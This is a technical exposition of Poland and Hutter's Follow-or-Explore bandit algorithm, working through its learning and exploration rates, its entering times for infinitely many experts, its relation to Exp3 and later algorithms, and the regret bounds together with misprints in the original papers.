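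FoE draws new bonuses for every block in which it doesn't explore. If the bonuses were fixed, an adversary that can see the master's past choices could gradually work them out and then predict the next choice. With new draws, it can work out only the probability of each choice. Hutter and Poland show that drawing the bonuses once, at the beginning, gives the same expected loss against an oblivious adversary, and they use this shortcut in their proofs.

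Drawing the bonuses from an exponential distribution also keeps the leader stable. However large a bonus an expert needed to lead, the chance that its bonus exceeded that amount by more than x, given that it leads, is $e^{-x}$. So if a new recorded loss worsens the leader's score by 0.01, the same expert would still lead, with the same bonuses, in at least 99% of cases. The proofs depend on this stability because they compare FoE with an imaginary learner that already knows the current block's recorded losses when it chooses.

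### Complexity and a misprint

The term $k^i=-\ln w^i$ penalizes experts with low prior weight. If two experts have weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and no losses yet, their complexities $k^i$ are 0.22 and 1.61. The difference is ln 4, so the less trusted expert leads with probability ½ × ¼ = 0.125. A good record can eventually outweigh this penalty, because the penalty never grows but the part of the score that reflects past losses can.

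The pseudocode in Poland and Hutter's paper on repeated games has $+\ln w^i$ instead of $k^i$. This must be a misprint, since it would reverse the penalty and make the less trusted expert in the example lead with probability 0.875. In an infinite list of experts, those with the smallest weights would have the greatest advantage. Their main paper on FoE has the correct sign. The misprint makes no difference when all weights are equal, as they were in the game experiments, because it then changes every score by the same amount.

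### How fast the master should learn

The learning rate $\eta_t$ converts losses into points in the score. The higher it is, the more the records count relative to the bonuses, so the master behaves much like the unperturbed leader at a high rate and chooses almost at random at a low one. The table shows the expected regret after 10,000 rounds with full feedback and a constant learning rate in two opposite situations, the alternating sequence above and a sequence in which one expert loses 0.2 in every round and the other loses 0.8.

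| Learning rate | Regret on the alternating sequence | Regret when one expert is clearly better |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,967 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 244 | 5 |
| 0.01 | 25 | 50 |
| 0.001 | 3 | 499 |

A high learning rate would be best in the second situation, but the master isn't told which situation it is in. The regret is about $\eta T/4$ in the first situation and about $1/(2\eta)$ in the second. The two are equal when the learning rate is $\sqrt{2/T}$. For 10,000 rounds, this rate is 0.014 and the regret is about 35 in both situations. For a million rounds, the rate is 0.0014. The right learning rate therefore depends on how long the game lasts. If the length isn't given in advance, the master can lower the rate as the game goes on.

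For full feedback, Hutter and Poland also consider a learning rate that depends on the losses so far, roughly as the square root of complexity divided by loss. The master then learns quickly as long as a good expert loses little. FoE's rates depend only on the block number.

### Why the exploration rate has to fall at the right speed

A constant exploration rate leaves a permanent gap, as in Farias and Megiddo's constant-frequency variant. For example, if the exploration rate is 0.1 and the two experts lose 0.2 and 0.8 per block, the gap is 0.03 per block.

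The exploration rate can also fall too fast. At a rate of $1/t^2$, the expected number of exploratory blocks in an endless game is only about 1.6. An expert that did badly in its only test would never get another, and an untested expert would keep its perfect record. The estimates would stop changing, and if the learning rate also kept falling, their effect on the scores would fade and the master would end up choosing at random among equally weighted experts.

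With an exploration rate of $1/t$, exploration never stops, but the loss estimates become too noisy to be useful. Two experts share about ten exploratory blocks in the first 10,000. If the 10,000th block is exploratory and the sampled expert has a loss of 0.5, the master records that loss as 10,000, twice what an expert losing 0.5 per block has actually lost by then. For such an expert, the standard deviation of the estimated total after $T$ blocks is $0.5T$, equal to the true total, so the relative error doesn't shrink as $T$ grows.

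Poland and Hutter chose

$$\gamma_t=t^{-1/4},\qquad \eta_t=t^{-3/4}.$$

With this exploration rate, the same expert's estimated total after 10,000 blocks has a standard deviation of about 194, which is 4% of the true total of 5,000. After 100 million blocks, the standard deviation is 0.13% of the true total. The number of exploratory blocks grows as $\tfrac43 t^{3/4}$, which is 1,333 in the first 10,000 blocks and 1.33 million in the first 100 million. The share of blocks spent exploring therefore shrinks, although the number of tests grows without limit.

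The next table shows both rates over time for two experts. The last column gives $1/\eta_t$, the average size of the bonus in units of loss.

| Block | Exploration rate | Learning rate | A loss of 0.5 enters the record as | Effect on the score | Average bonus, as a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 2 | 0.25 | 8 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 10 | 0.01 | 1,000 |
| 100 million | 0.01 | 0.000001 | 100 | 0.0001 | 1 million |

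The recorded losses grow as tests become rarer, so the learning rate has to fall faster than the exploration rate. Otherwise, single observations would keep changing the ranking.

The growing blocks explain why the exponent is 3/4 when 1/2 would do for losses with a fixed limit. A recorded loss can be as large as $nB_t/\gamma_t$. It worsens an expert's score by up to $\eta_t$ times this amount, which also limits the probability that the leader changes, and the loss at stake when it does is again at most $nB_t/\gamma_t$. Since recording happens only with probability $\gamma_t$, a block's expected cost from this instability is at most

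$$\gamma_t\,\eta_t\Bigl(\frac{nB_t}{\gamma_t}\Bigr)^2=\frac{\eta_t\,n^2B_t^2}{\gamma_t}.$$

For one-step blocks and $\eta_t=t^{-1/2}$, this is $n^2t^{-1/4}$, which goes to zero. Poland and Hutter used that learning rate in January 2005 for equally weighted experts with bounded losses. If blocks grow as $t^{1/8}$, however, the same rate gives $n^2$ in every block, and the guarantee fails. Lowering the rate to $t^{-3/4}$, which the July paper uses throughout, restores $n^2t^{-1/4}$.

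The lower rate makes the master slow to respond to differences in estimated loss. Ignoring estimation errors, if one expert is worse by 0.6 per one-step block, it is the perturbed leader in only about 0.1% of the non-exploratory blocks around block 10,000, and exploration accounts for nearly all the remaining mistakes. If the difference is 0.1, the worse expert still leads in about 18% of those non-exploratory blocks, and its share falls below 1% only after about 2.3 million blocks.

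### Exponential weights as an alternative

The best-known algorithm for the same kind of feedback is Exp3, short for "exponential-weight algorithm for exploration and exploitation". Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2002), in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, describe it for rewards between 0 and 1. Exp3 gives each of n options a weight $w_i$, starting at 1, and chooses option i at step t with probability

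$$p_i(t)=(1-\gamma)\,\frac{w_i(t)}{\sum_j w_j(t)}+\frac{\gamma}{n}.$$

After receiving the reward $x_i(t)$ of the chosen option, the algorithm multiplies that option's weight by $\exp\bigl(\gamma\,\hat x_i(t)/n\bigr)$, where $\hat x_i(t)=x_i(t)/p_i(t)$. The other weights stay the same.

Exp3 shares FoE's two main ingredients. The term γ/n forces exploration, and dividing by $p_i(t)$ keeps the estimates unbiased. But Exp3 can learn from every step, because it divides by the full probability of its choice, which its formula gives directly. The constant γ sets both the exploration rate and the learning rate. No estimate can exceed n/γ, so a single step multiplies a weight by at most e, about 2.72.

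Exponential weights and random bonuses are closely related ways of choosing an expert from the experts' past records. If one of two experts trails by 3 points in the score, exponential bonuses put it ahead with probability 0.025, while exponential weights would choose it with probability 0.047. Poland and Hutter preferred the random-bonus method, known as the perturbed leader, because its analysis stays simple when the learning rate changes over time. Hutter and Poland had already extended it to experts with arbitrary prior weights under full feedback.

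Basic Exp3 requires the length of the game to be known in advance. For 10,000 steps and two options, Auer and colleagues' formula gives γ = 0.009, and the expected regret is at most 310. If the game continues with the same γ, their bound on regret per step never falls below about 0.015. Their second algorithm, Exp3.1, removes the need for a known length by starting with a low guess of the best option's total reward. When the reward estimates approach the guess, it quadruples the guess, halves γ and restarts Exp3 with fresh weights. FoE also works without a known length, but it lowers its rates a little in every block instead of restarting.

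Over 10,000 steps, Exp3 with γ = 0.009 makes about 90 exploratory draws, whereas FoE uses 1,333 blocks for exploration. This extra exploration makes FoE's estimates for rarely used experts more reliable. If Exp3 almost always chooses one of two options and the other has a reward of 0.5 per step, the estimated total for the other option has a standard deviation of about 740 after 10,000 steps. For FoE, with a loss of the same size, the standard deviation is 194. Auer and colleagues warn that this variance could raise Exp3's regret in a particular run to the order of $T^{3/4}$, although its expected regret grows only with $\sqrt T$.

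*Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) presents a later, simpler version of Exp3 for losses. Its learning rate falls as $\sqrt{\ln n/(tn)}$. It has no exploration term and doesn't need restarts or a known horizon.

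## Infinitely many experts and the class of all programs

FoE divides each loss it records by the probability of observing it. In an infinite list of experts, some weights are arbitrarily small, so the recorded losses have no upper limit. Suppose the master explores in one block out of ten and draws experts from the prior. It would record a loss of 0.5 as 10 for an expert with weight 1/2, and as 5.2 million for an expert with weight $2^{-20}$.

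These estimates would still be right on average, but without a limit on recorded losses, no learning rate is low enough to keep the leader stable.

Small weights are much less of a problem under full feedback. In the algorithm from *Prediction with Expert Advice by Following the Perturbed Leader for General Weights* (Hutter and Poland, 2004), an expert with weight $2^{-500}$ merely starts with a penalty of 347 points.

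### Entering times

Poland and Hutter solve the problem by admitting experts one after another. Each expert i has an entering time $\tau^i$, and the master cannot follow it before that block. Experts with higher weights enter earlier. The master chooses the perturbed leader from the active experts, and when it explores, it draws from the prior restricted to them:

$$u^i_t=\frac{w^i}{\sum_{j\,:\,\tau^j\le t}w^j}\quad\text{if }\tau^i\le t,\qquad u^i_t=0\ \text{ otherwise.}$$

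If the master explores expert i and observes a loss of $\ell$, it records $\ell/(\gamma_t u^i_t)$. No recorded loss can exceed

$$\hat B_t=\frac{B_t}{\gamma_t\,\min\{w^i:\tau^i\le t\}}.$$

In every block, the master adds this maximum to the estimated loss of each expert that has not entered yet.

For example, suppose two experts with weights 1/2 and 1/4 are active, the exploration rate is 1/256 and blocks last one step. An exploratory draw picks the first expert with probability 2/3 and the second with probability 1/3. The master records a loss of 1 as 384 for the first expert and 768 for the second, and it assigns a loss of 1,024 to every inactive expert.

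Without the charge, a new expert would enter with an estimated loss of 0, an undeserved advantage over all the experts that had already accumulated losses. Poland (2005) notes in *FPL Analysis for Adaptive Bandits* that a bound relative to such an expert may be difficult to obtain. With the charge, no newcomer can have a better record than an active expert, and the proof relies on this. The newcomer's large initial handicap becomes a constant in the regret bound.

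### What the published schedule means

For arbitrary weights and growing blocks, Poland and Hutter let expert $i$, with weight $w^i$, enter at block $\tau^i=\lceil (w^i)^{-16}\rceil$. An expert with weight 1/2 enters at block 65,536, one with weight 1/4 at block 4,294,967,296 and one with weight 1/8 at about block 281 trillion. An expert with weight $2^{-500}$ enters at block $2^{8000}$, a number with 2,409 digits.

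The exponent limits the size of the recorded losses, because any expert active at block t has a weight of at least $t^{-1/16}$. Since $\gamma_t=t^{-1/4}$ and $B_t\le t^{1/16}$, no recorded loss exceeds $t^{3/8}$. With a learning rate of $t^{-3/4}$, the expected loss from instability is at most $\gamma_t\eta_t\hat B_t^2\le t^{-1/4}$ per block, which goes to zero. The lower bound on the weights also means that at most $t^{1/16}$ experts can be active at block t, so at most five are active after a trillion blocks.

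As written, the algorithm has no active experts before the first one enters. If the largest weight is 1/2, the pseudocode requires the master to pick the best expert from an empty set for 65,535 blocks. An easy repair is to let the master take arbitrary actions until an expert enters. These blocks last one step each, so the repair adds at most 65,535 to the total loss and does not affect the long-run average.

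Learning doesn't start with the first entry either. If the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the master has only one expert to follow until block 4.3 billion, by which time it has taken about 12.8 billion actions. The second expert then enters with an accumulated charge of about 5.3 trillion, roughly 400 times the most it could have lost in that time. Even if the second expert never lost anything and the first lost 1 at every step, the second expert's expected record would not be the better one until about step 5.3 trillion. The schedule works for proving a limit theorem, because every expert enters eventually and its handicap becomes negligible in the long run, but nobody could use it to run an agent.

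Entering times are unnecessary for a finite class with equal weights. In their January 2005 paper, Poland and Hutter made all experts in such a class active from the start. Under the general formula, each of the 16 lookup tables in their game experiments would not have become active until block $2^{64}$.

Poland worked out how far a different exponent could help when blocks last one step. If experts enter at block $w^{-a}$ and the exploration and learning rates are adjusted to match, the part of the regret bound that depends on time grows as T to the power 2/3 + 2/(3a):

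| Exponent a | Entry with weight 1/2 | Entry with weight 1/4 | Entry with weight $2^{-500}$ | Growth of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 256 | $2^{2000}$ | $T^{0.83}$ |
| 8 | 256 | 65,536 | $2^{4000}$ | $T^{0.75}$ |
| 16 | 65,536 | 4.3 billion | $2^{8000}$ | $T^{0.71}$ |

Earlier entry requires a lower learning rate, because the master must handle larger recorded losses sooner. At a = 2, the bound grows as fast as T and so guarantees nothing. Within this family of schedules, an expert with weight $2^{-500}$ must therefore always enter after block $2^{1000}$. The pseudocode for Poland's version has the wrong sign in front of ln w, the same misprint as in the paper on repeated games, but here it matters because the weights are unequal.

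### One expert for every program

With entering times, the list of experts can include every program. Poland and Hutter take a fixed universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and list its valid programs as bit strings, with the ith program as expert i. The master consults an expert by giving it the relevant input and reading the recommendation from its output. If there are only two possible actions, the first bit of the output is enough. If a program never halts, Poland and Hutter fill its output with zeros by convention.

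Each program has weight $2^{-\text{length}}$. There are $2^L$ strings of L bits, so if every string were a valid program, the programs of any one length would already have a total weight of 1. The usual solution is to choose a programming language in which no valid program is the beginning of another, which keeps the total weight of all programs at or below 1. The weights follow the universal prior, which Ray Solomonoff developed for prediction, and AIXI weights its programs the same way.

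Every computable strategy is in this class, because some program computes it, so FoE's long-run guarantee covers them all.

Under the published schedule, each extra bit of program length multiplies a strategy's entering time by 65,536, so the choice of programming language matters much more than usual. Switching languages lengthens a program by at most the size of a translator, which theorists normally treat as a harmless constant. Here, a 100-bit translator could multiply the entering time by $2^{1600}$. Poland and Hutter's example of a good strategy for a moderately complex task is 500 bits long, about as much information as 62 characters of plain text.

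### What a computer could run

No computer can run this universal agent as described. When a program has run for a long time without an answer, the master must determine whether the program will ever halt to choose between waiting and using the default output. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can do this.

FoE consults only one program at a time, but this doesn't avoid the problem. The master explores an active program of weight w with probability at least $w\,t^{-1/4}$ in block t. These probabilities add up to infinity, so with probability 1 the master eventually draws every program in the list, including those that never halt. If it waited for one of those to answer, it would wait forever.

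Poland and Hutter solved this in July 2005 by adding a limit on computing time. The master aborts a program after $C_t$ operations, where $C_t$ can be any computable function that grows with t, such as $2^t$. A strategy keeps its guarantee if some program for it stays within the limit from some point on, because a finite number of aborted recommendations doesn't affect the long-run average. A strategy that keeps exceeding the limit loses the guarantee, as could happen with $C_t=2^t$ if the strategy checks all $4^t$ sequences of t moves at its t-th decision.

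So one version of FoE competes with every computable strategy and another version is computable, but no version does both. A cleverer choice of $C_t$ can't change this. For any computable master with two possible actions, an environment can calculate from the history which action the master is more likely to take next, then assign a loss of 1 to that action and 0 to the other. The master loses at least about 1/2 per step on average. A strategy that repeats the environment's calculation and takes the other action loses nothing. This strategy is computable because the master is, but it needs more computing time than the master allows its experts.

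With the limit of $2^t$ operations, the algorithm is also computable only in principle. At block 65,536, when the first expert with weight 1/2 could enter, a program that never halts would run for $2^{65{,}536}$ operations before being stopped. A limit of $t^2$ would stop it after 4.3 billion operations, which take seconds on an ordinary processor, but would cover fewer strategies.

AIXI is incomputable for a related reason, though it would need far more information, because each step depends on what infinitely many programs will do. Hutter's computable version, AIXItl, limits both the length and the running time of the programs it considers, but the number of operations per step is still of the order of $2^l$ times the time limit, where l is the maximum length in bits. FoE never has to run all the short programs in a single step, but it has to wait for them to enter and then test them one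 by one. The number of programs grows exponentially with their length in both designs, so considering longer programs means that FoE mainly needs more experience, while AIXItl needs more computation.

### Later algorithms for countably many options

Poland and Hutter believed theirs was the first algorithm for bandit problems with countably many options and no assumption about how the losses arise. Poland returned to countable decision sets and reactive environments in a 2008 journal article.

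The search becomes much easier if good options are common. In *Algorithms for Infinitely Many-Armed Bandits*, Wang, Audibert and Munos (2008) study problems with more options than the learner has time to try. They assume that each newly drawn option has a certain probability of being close to the best. Their algorithms draw a limited number of options at random and choose among them using optimistic estimates of average reward. For some cases, they prove that the regret is as low as possible up to logarithmic factors.

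Kalvit and Zeevi, in *From Finite to Countable-Armed Bandits*, assume that the options belong to a finite number of types, each with its own average reward and a fixed share of the population. The learner knows how many types there are, but not which options belong to which type. Expected regret then grows only as the logarithm of the number of plays. If one option in ten is of the best type, ten random draws will include one such option on average. Such an assumption seems unlikely to hold for a list of all programs, where a good strategy may be extremely rare.

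*Nonstochastic Bandits with Infinitely Many Experts* (Meng, Sarkar and Dahleh, 2021) makes no assumptions about randomness. It assumes a finite number K of actions and an oblivious adversary. Each expert recommends a probability for every action, and the learner sees the recommendations of all the experts it consults. When the learner receives the reward for an action, it can credit each of these experts according to the probability that expert gave to the action. To estimate the reward, the algorithm divides by the probability with which it chose the action, which it keeps above a fixed minimum, rather than by an expert's weight. This avoids the unbounded estimates that made entering times necessary in FoE.

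Their algorithm, Best Expert Search (BEES), still has to limit the number of experts, because it can't consult infinitely many at once. It works in epochs. Epoch l lasts $C\,2^l$ steps, and the learner consults the first $c\,2^{\alpha l}$ experts in the list, where C, c and α are positive integers chosen in advance. Within each epoch, it runs a variant of Exp4, which extends Exp3 to expert advice. The order of the list plays the role of the prior. With suitable settings, and provided that each epoch includes an expert that recommends all actions equally, the regret is with high probability at most of the order of

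$$(i^*)^{1/\alpha}K+\sqrt{\alpha KT},$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $i^*$ is the position of the best expert. The first term covers the time before the best expert joins.

In Meng and colleagues' simulations, with ten actions and α = c = 1, the formula for C gives 58. The best expert was ninth in the list, so it joined in the fourth epoch, after 812 steps. An expert in position 1,000 would join after 59,276 steps. In FoE, if the list is in decreasing order of weight, the thousandth expert has a weight of at most 1/1,000 and can't join before block $10^{48}$.

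BEES is still far too slow for the class of all programs. A 500-bit program may be around position $2^{500}$, and with α = 1 the first term of the bound grows in proportion to the position. A higher α reduces the delay, but memory use grows roughly as $T^\alpha$.

Meng and colleagues also report that Exp4 would have an expected regret of order $\sqrt{KT\ln i^*}$ if it could consult the whole infinite list at every step. For two actions, a million steps and position $i^*=2^{500}$, this is about 26,000, or 0.026 per step, up to a constant factor. The obstacle is therefore computation when experts share a small number of actions in a passive problem. Evidence about a good expert accumulates quickly because each action provides evidence about every expert that might have recommended it.

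Reactive environments remove much of this advantage. To learn what an expert would achieve over a block, the master needs to see the results of the whole sequence of actions the expert would have taken. With two actions and blocks of ten steps, there are 1,024 possible sequences, and each further step doubles the number, so the master learns less about the experts it isn't following as the blocks grow.

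## Regret bounds and how confidence is controlled

In the long run, FoE's average loss is no higher than that of any expert in its class. Poland and Hutter prove this by placing five other losses between FoE's loss and the best expert's, then showing that each loss in the sequence exceeds the next by at most a known amount. These amounts add up to the regret bound. Most of the steps come from McMahan and Blum or from Kalai and Vempala, but the new proof also allows losses that grow over time and infinitely many experts.

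### Six comparisons

Suppose there are n experts with equal weights, and no expert can lose more than $B_t$ in block t. After T blocks, the comparisons are:

| This loss | exceeds this one | by at most |
|---|---|---|
| FoE's actual loss | FoE's expected loss | $\sqrt{2\ln(4/\delta)\sum_t B_t^2}$ |
| FoE's expected loss | the perturbed leader's true loss | $\sum_t\gamma_tB_t$ |
| The leader's true loss | the leader's estimated loss | 0 |
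| The leader's estimated loss | the estimated loss of a learner that sees one step ahead | $\sum_t \eta_t n^2B_t^2/\gamma_t$ |
| The lookahead learner's estimated loss | the best expert's estimated loss | $\ln n/\eta_T$ |
| The best expert's estimated loss | the best expert's true loss | $\sqrt{2\ln(4/\delta)\sum_t n^2B_t^2/\gamma_t^2}$ |

Here δ is the probability that the bound fails, so 1 − δ is its confidence level. The two terms that contain δ account for unlucky outcomes.

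FoE's expected loss in a block is its loss averaged over the coin, the exploratory draw and the bonuses, given everything that happened before. The actual loss can be higher or lower, but over many blocks these differences largely cancel out.

The perturbed leader's true loss is the loss FoE would incur if it followed the leader in every block. But FoE explores with probability $\gamma_t$, and in the worst case it loses $B_t$ in an exploratory block where the leader would have lost nothing.

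Replacing true losses with estimated ones does not change the loss on average, because the estimates are unbiased. Poland notes that, oddly, the leader's estimated loss is above zero only in exploratory blocks, where the leader did not choose the action.

The lookahead learner chooses like the perturbed leader, except that its estimates include what the master will record in the current block. Nobody could run it, but it is useful in the proof. If the block isn't exploratory, the master records only zeros and the two learners choose the same way. If the block is exploratory, the new record worsens an expert's score by at most $x=\eta_t nB_t/\gamma_t$. Because exponential bonuses keep the leader stable, the lookahead learner's expected estimated loss is then at least $1-x$ times the leader's.

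With two experts and one-step blocks, the largest possible record at block 10,000 is 20 and the learning rate is 0.001, so their product x is 0.02. Looking ahead saves at most 2% of 20, or 0.4, and only in exploratory blocks, which are one in ten. The expected saving is therefore at most 0.04 per block.

A learner that sees each round's losses before choosing needs little else to do well. In the alternating sequence that made the unperturbed leader lose a full point in almost every round, an unperturbed lookahead learner loses nothing. It always picks the expert whose total will be lower after the round, which is the one with no loss in that round.

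The general proof is by induction. Suppose the lookahead learner's total loss after t rounds is no higher than any expert's. Let J be the expert with the lowest total after round t + 1. The learner follows J in that round, so both add the same loss. The learner's total was no higher than J's before the round, so it is still no higher afterwards, and J's total is the lowest of any expert's.

The random bonuses complicate this argument slightly because they act like a head start. The largest of n bonuses averages at most 1 + ln n, while any particular expert's bonus averages 1, so the difference is at most ln n. Dividing this by the learning rate converts it into units of loss, which gives at most 693 for two experts at block 10,000.

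The last comparison covers the case where exploration happens to sample the best expert in its worst blocks. The expert's estimated total loss is then too high, so a master that matches the estimate may still have a much higher loss than the expert's true loss.

### Balancing the exponents

Let the exploration rate be $\gamma_t=t^{-a}$, the learning rate $\eta_t=t^{-b}$ and the block length $B_t=t^{c}$. The sum of $t^x$ over T blocks grows as $T^{x+1}$ for x above −1. Ignoring the dependence on n and δ, the costs grow as follows:

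| Source of the cost | General exponent of T | a = 1/4, b = 1/2, c = 0 | a = 1/4, b = 3/4, c = 1/8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random bonuses | b | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Not seeing one step ahead | 1 + a − b + 2c | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Exploration | 1 − a + c | 3/4 | 7/8 |
| Errors in the best expert's estimate | 1/2 + a + c | 3/4 | 7/8 |

Luck in FoE's own choices adds a cost with exponent 1/2 + c, which is always smaller than the exponent for estimation errors.

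The largest exponent determines the bound. In their January 2005 paper, Poland and Hutter obtain $T^{3/4}$ for one-step blocks and $T^{7/8}$ for blocks that grow as $t^{1/8}$, both multiplied by $n^2\sqrt{\ln T}$.

The exponents for exploration and estimation errors always add up to 3/2 + 2c, so the larger is at least 3/4 + c, with equality at a = 1/4. Exploring more than this wastes too many blocks, and exploring less makes the recorded losses too large for the proof. The learning rate is less constrained, since any b from 1/2 + c to 3/4 + c gives the same overall rate.

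These exponents hide large constants. The next table shows the bound for two experts and one-step blocks, with the July rates ($t^{-1/4}$ for exploration and $t^{-3/4}$ for learning) and a failure probability of $1/T^2$:

| Cost | After 10,000 blocks | After 100 million blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Luck in FoE's choices | 629 | 87,000 |
| Exploration | 1,333 | 1.33 million |
| Not seeing one step ahead | 794 | 80,000 |
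| Random bonuses | 693 | 690,000 |
| Errors in the best expert's estimate | 10,278 | 14.3 million |
| Total | 13,727 | 16.5 million |
| Total per block | 1.37 | 0.165 |

A master's regret cannot exceed 1 per one-step block, so the guarantee is trivially true for about the first 40,000 blocks. Estimation errors account for most of the total in both columns.

### Keeping luck under control

Azuma's inequality covers both costs that come from luck. It applies to a running total whose next change has an expected value of zero, whatever happened before, and never exceeds a known limit. If the limits are $c_1,\dots,c_T$, the probability that the total ends up above λ is at most

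$$2\exp\Bigl(-\frac{\lambda^2}{2\sum_t c_t^2}\Bigr).$$

The difference between FoE's actual and expected loss is such a total, with limits $B_t$, and so is the difference between an expert's estimated and true loss, with limits $nB_t/\gamma_t$. Setting each probability to δ/2 and solving for λ gives the two square roots in the table of comparisons. Each bound fails with probability at most δ/2, so both hold with probability at least 1 − δ.

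The regret bound grows slowly as the required confidence rises, because δ appears only inside a logarithm. For 10,000 one-step blocks, luck in FoE's choices adds at most 296 to the regret if δ is 5%, and at most 629 if δ is one in a hundred million.

A bound that holds with 95% probability at each time could still fail infinitely often in an endless game. Poland and Hutter therefore let the failure probability shrink over time by setting $\delta_T=T^{-2}$. These probabilities have a finite sum (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … is about 1.64), so by the Borel-Cantelli lemma, with probability 1 the bound fails only finitely many times. After the last failure, the average regret per block stays below a constant times $T^{-1/8}\sqrt{\ln T}$, which goes to zero. The failure probabilities after block 1,000 add up to less than 0.001, so with at least 99.9% probability the bound holds at every later block.

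With infinitely many experts, this argument applies to one expert at a time. But the class is countable, and a countable union of events with probability zero has probability zero, so FoE is asymptotically optimal with respect to all experts at once. The time it needs differs from expert to expert.

Choosing $\delta_T=T^{-1}$ would not be enough, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. The bounds contain the factor $\sqrt{\ln T}$ because $\delta_T=T^{-2}$ gives $\ln(4/\delta_T)=\ln 4+2\ln T$.

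The main theorem in the July paper has a misprint. The square root term for estimation errors contains the sum of the largest possible recorded losses, but it should contain the sum of their squares. The lemma the theorem builds on and the January version both have the square. The misprint does not affect the rates that Poland and Hutter derive from the theorem, because those rates are based on the squared losses.

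The proof has a small gap. The lemma about the lookahead learner compares the learner's estimated loss, averaged over the exploratory draw in each block, with an expert's record from the draws that actually occurred. If the coin never showed "explore", every expert's record would be zero but the average would not, so the inequality can't hold for every history. Such histories are very unlikely, and applying Azuma's inequality once more covers them. This adds a term to the bound no larger than the one for the estimation errors, so the rates stay the same, but the table's total for 100 million blocks would nearly double. The bounds on expected regret don't have this problem.

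Auer and colleagues use the same combination of $T^{-2}$ and the Borel-Cantelli lemma for a variant of Exp3 called Exp3.P. Exp3.P adds an allowance to every option's estimated reward, with a larger allowance for options it rarely chooses, so that a good option is unlikely to look worse than it is. With two options, 100 million steps and the same confidence level, their bound is about 484,000, compared with 16.5 million for FoE. Exp3.P has to know the number of steps in advance unless it uses restarts.

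### From blocks to steps

A bound stated in blocks gives little information about how long an agent has to act, because the blocks grow longer. If block $t$ has length $t^c$, the first $T$ blocks contain on the order of $T^{1+c}$ steps. The losses need no conversion, because a block's loss is already the sum of the losses in its steps.

For equally weighted experts and blocks that grow as $t^{1/8}$, the number of blocks is of the order of $\tilde T^{8/9}$ after $\tilde T$ steps. The regret of $T^{7/8}$ therefore becomes $\tilde T^{7/9}$. The January paper has 8/9 as the exponent. For arbitrary weights, where blocks grow as $t^{1/16}$, the same substitution gives

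$$\frac{7}{8}\cdot\frac{16}{17}=\frac{14}{17}\approx 0.82,$$

whereas both papers have 15/17, or about 0.88. Both of their figures come out if one multiplies the regret by an extra block length before converting, which may be what happened. An agent that stops in the middle of a block can lose at most one additional block length, but this is an extra term in a sum and not a factor.

The final theorem is correct either way, because Poland and Hutter round the exponent up to 9/10 to absorb the logarithm, but the difference affects how fast learning appears to be. Direct substitution gives an average regret rate of $\tilde T^{-3/17}$. Ignoring the logarithm, halving the average regret at that rate takes about 51 times as many steps, compared with about a thousand times as many at $\tilde T^{-1/10}$.

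Counting in steps also loosens the limit on block growth. The bound per block goes to zero only if c is below 1/4, but the bound per step goes to zero whenever the regret grows more slowly than $T^{1+c}$. For equally weighted experts and the published rates, this holds for any c below 1/2. If the learning rate falls faster, block $t$ can even be $t$ steps long. With a = 1/4, b = 3/2 and c = 1, the theorem gives a regret of $T^{7/4}$, up to the logarithm, over about $T^2/2$ steps. The average regret per step then falls as $\tilde T^{-1/8}$, faster than the published rate of $\tilde T^{-1/10}$. Blocks of 100 steps would begin after about 5,000 steps, whereas under $t^{1/8}$ they don't begin until block $10^{16}$. So the proof does not require FoE to be as slow with reactive opponents as it is under its published schedules.

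### Unequal weights

For an arbitrary prior, Poland and Hutter prove that with probability at least $1-\tilde T^{-32/17}$, the regret with respect to an expert with weight w and complexity k is at most of the order of

$$\Bigl(\frac1w\Bigr)^{22}+k\,\tilde T^{9/10}.$$

The exponent −32/17 comes from expressing $\delta_T=T^{-2}$ in terms of steps, and the sum is still finite. The expected regret has a bound of the same order.

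The first term bounds the total loss that the master assigns to an expert during the $w^{-16}$ blocks before the expert enters. By then, blocks are up to $w^{-1}$ steps long, the exploration rate is $w^4$ and the smallest active weight is about $w$. Multiplying the number of blocks by the block length and dividing by the exploration rate and the smallest active weight gives $w^{-16-1-4-1}=w^{-22}$.

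This term is about 4.2 million for an expert with weight 1/2, about 17.6 trillion for weight 1/4, and a 3,312-digit number for a 500-bit program. The bound gives no guarantee about an expert until the number of steps exceeds this term, up to a constant factor.

The term is added to the time-dependent part of the bound, whereas the January bound for equal weights has $n^2$ as a factor. Poland calls this difference an artifact of the design and the proof and warns that it does not mean the version with entering times performs better. Experts with small weights enter late, which removes them from the time-dependent part, so the constant has to account for them.

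The other regret terms follow the same pattern as before. Measured in blocks, they grow as $T^{13/16}$ for exploration, $T^{3/4}$ for not seeing one step ahead, $(k+1)\,T^{3/4}$ for the bonuses and $T^{7/8}\sqrt{\ln T}$ for estimation errors. Complexity therefore affects only the bonus term. The estimation term is again the largest, so removing it would improve the rate.

### Poland's argument for adaptive adversaries

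The estimated and true losses need to be compared only because the adversary may be adaptive. The proof for the lookahead learner assumes that each expert gets one bonus for the whole game, which is safe against an oblivious adversary. Under full feedback, fresh bonuses make the result hold against an adaptive adversary too, because the learner's later choices don't depend on its earlier ones. Under bandit feedback, later choices do depend on earlier ones, because the master's choices determine what it observes. McMahan and Blum handled this dependence by bounding, with high probability, how far the estimates deviate from the true losses. This raised their regret bound from $T^{2/3}$ to $T^{3/4}\sqrt{\ln T}$.

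Poland found a simple way to avoid the detour. The actual game first runs to the end, with fresh bonuses in every block and an adversary that reacts as it likes. Poland then takes the losses and records from that game and considers a virtual learner that draws its bonuses only once. In each block, this learner chooses an expert using those bonuses and the records up to that block. The single set of bonuses has the same distribution as each fresh set, so in every block the virtual learner has the same expected loss as the actual perturbed leader.

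The virtual learner never takes an action, so the adversary has nothing to react to and can't find out the bonuses. The standard proof for fixed bonuses therefore applies to it. For the reference expert, the estimate only needs to be right on average in each block, given the history. The comparison that added $T^{1/2+a+c}$ to the regret bound now adds nothing in expectation.

In the example with two experts and 100 million one-step blocks, the expected regret is then at most 2.1 million, compared with the high-probability bound of 16.5 million.

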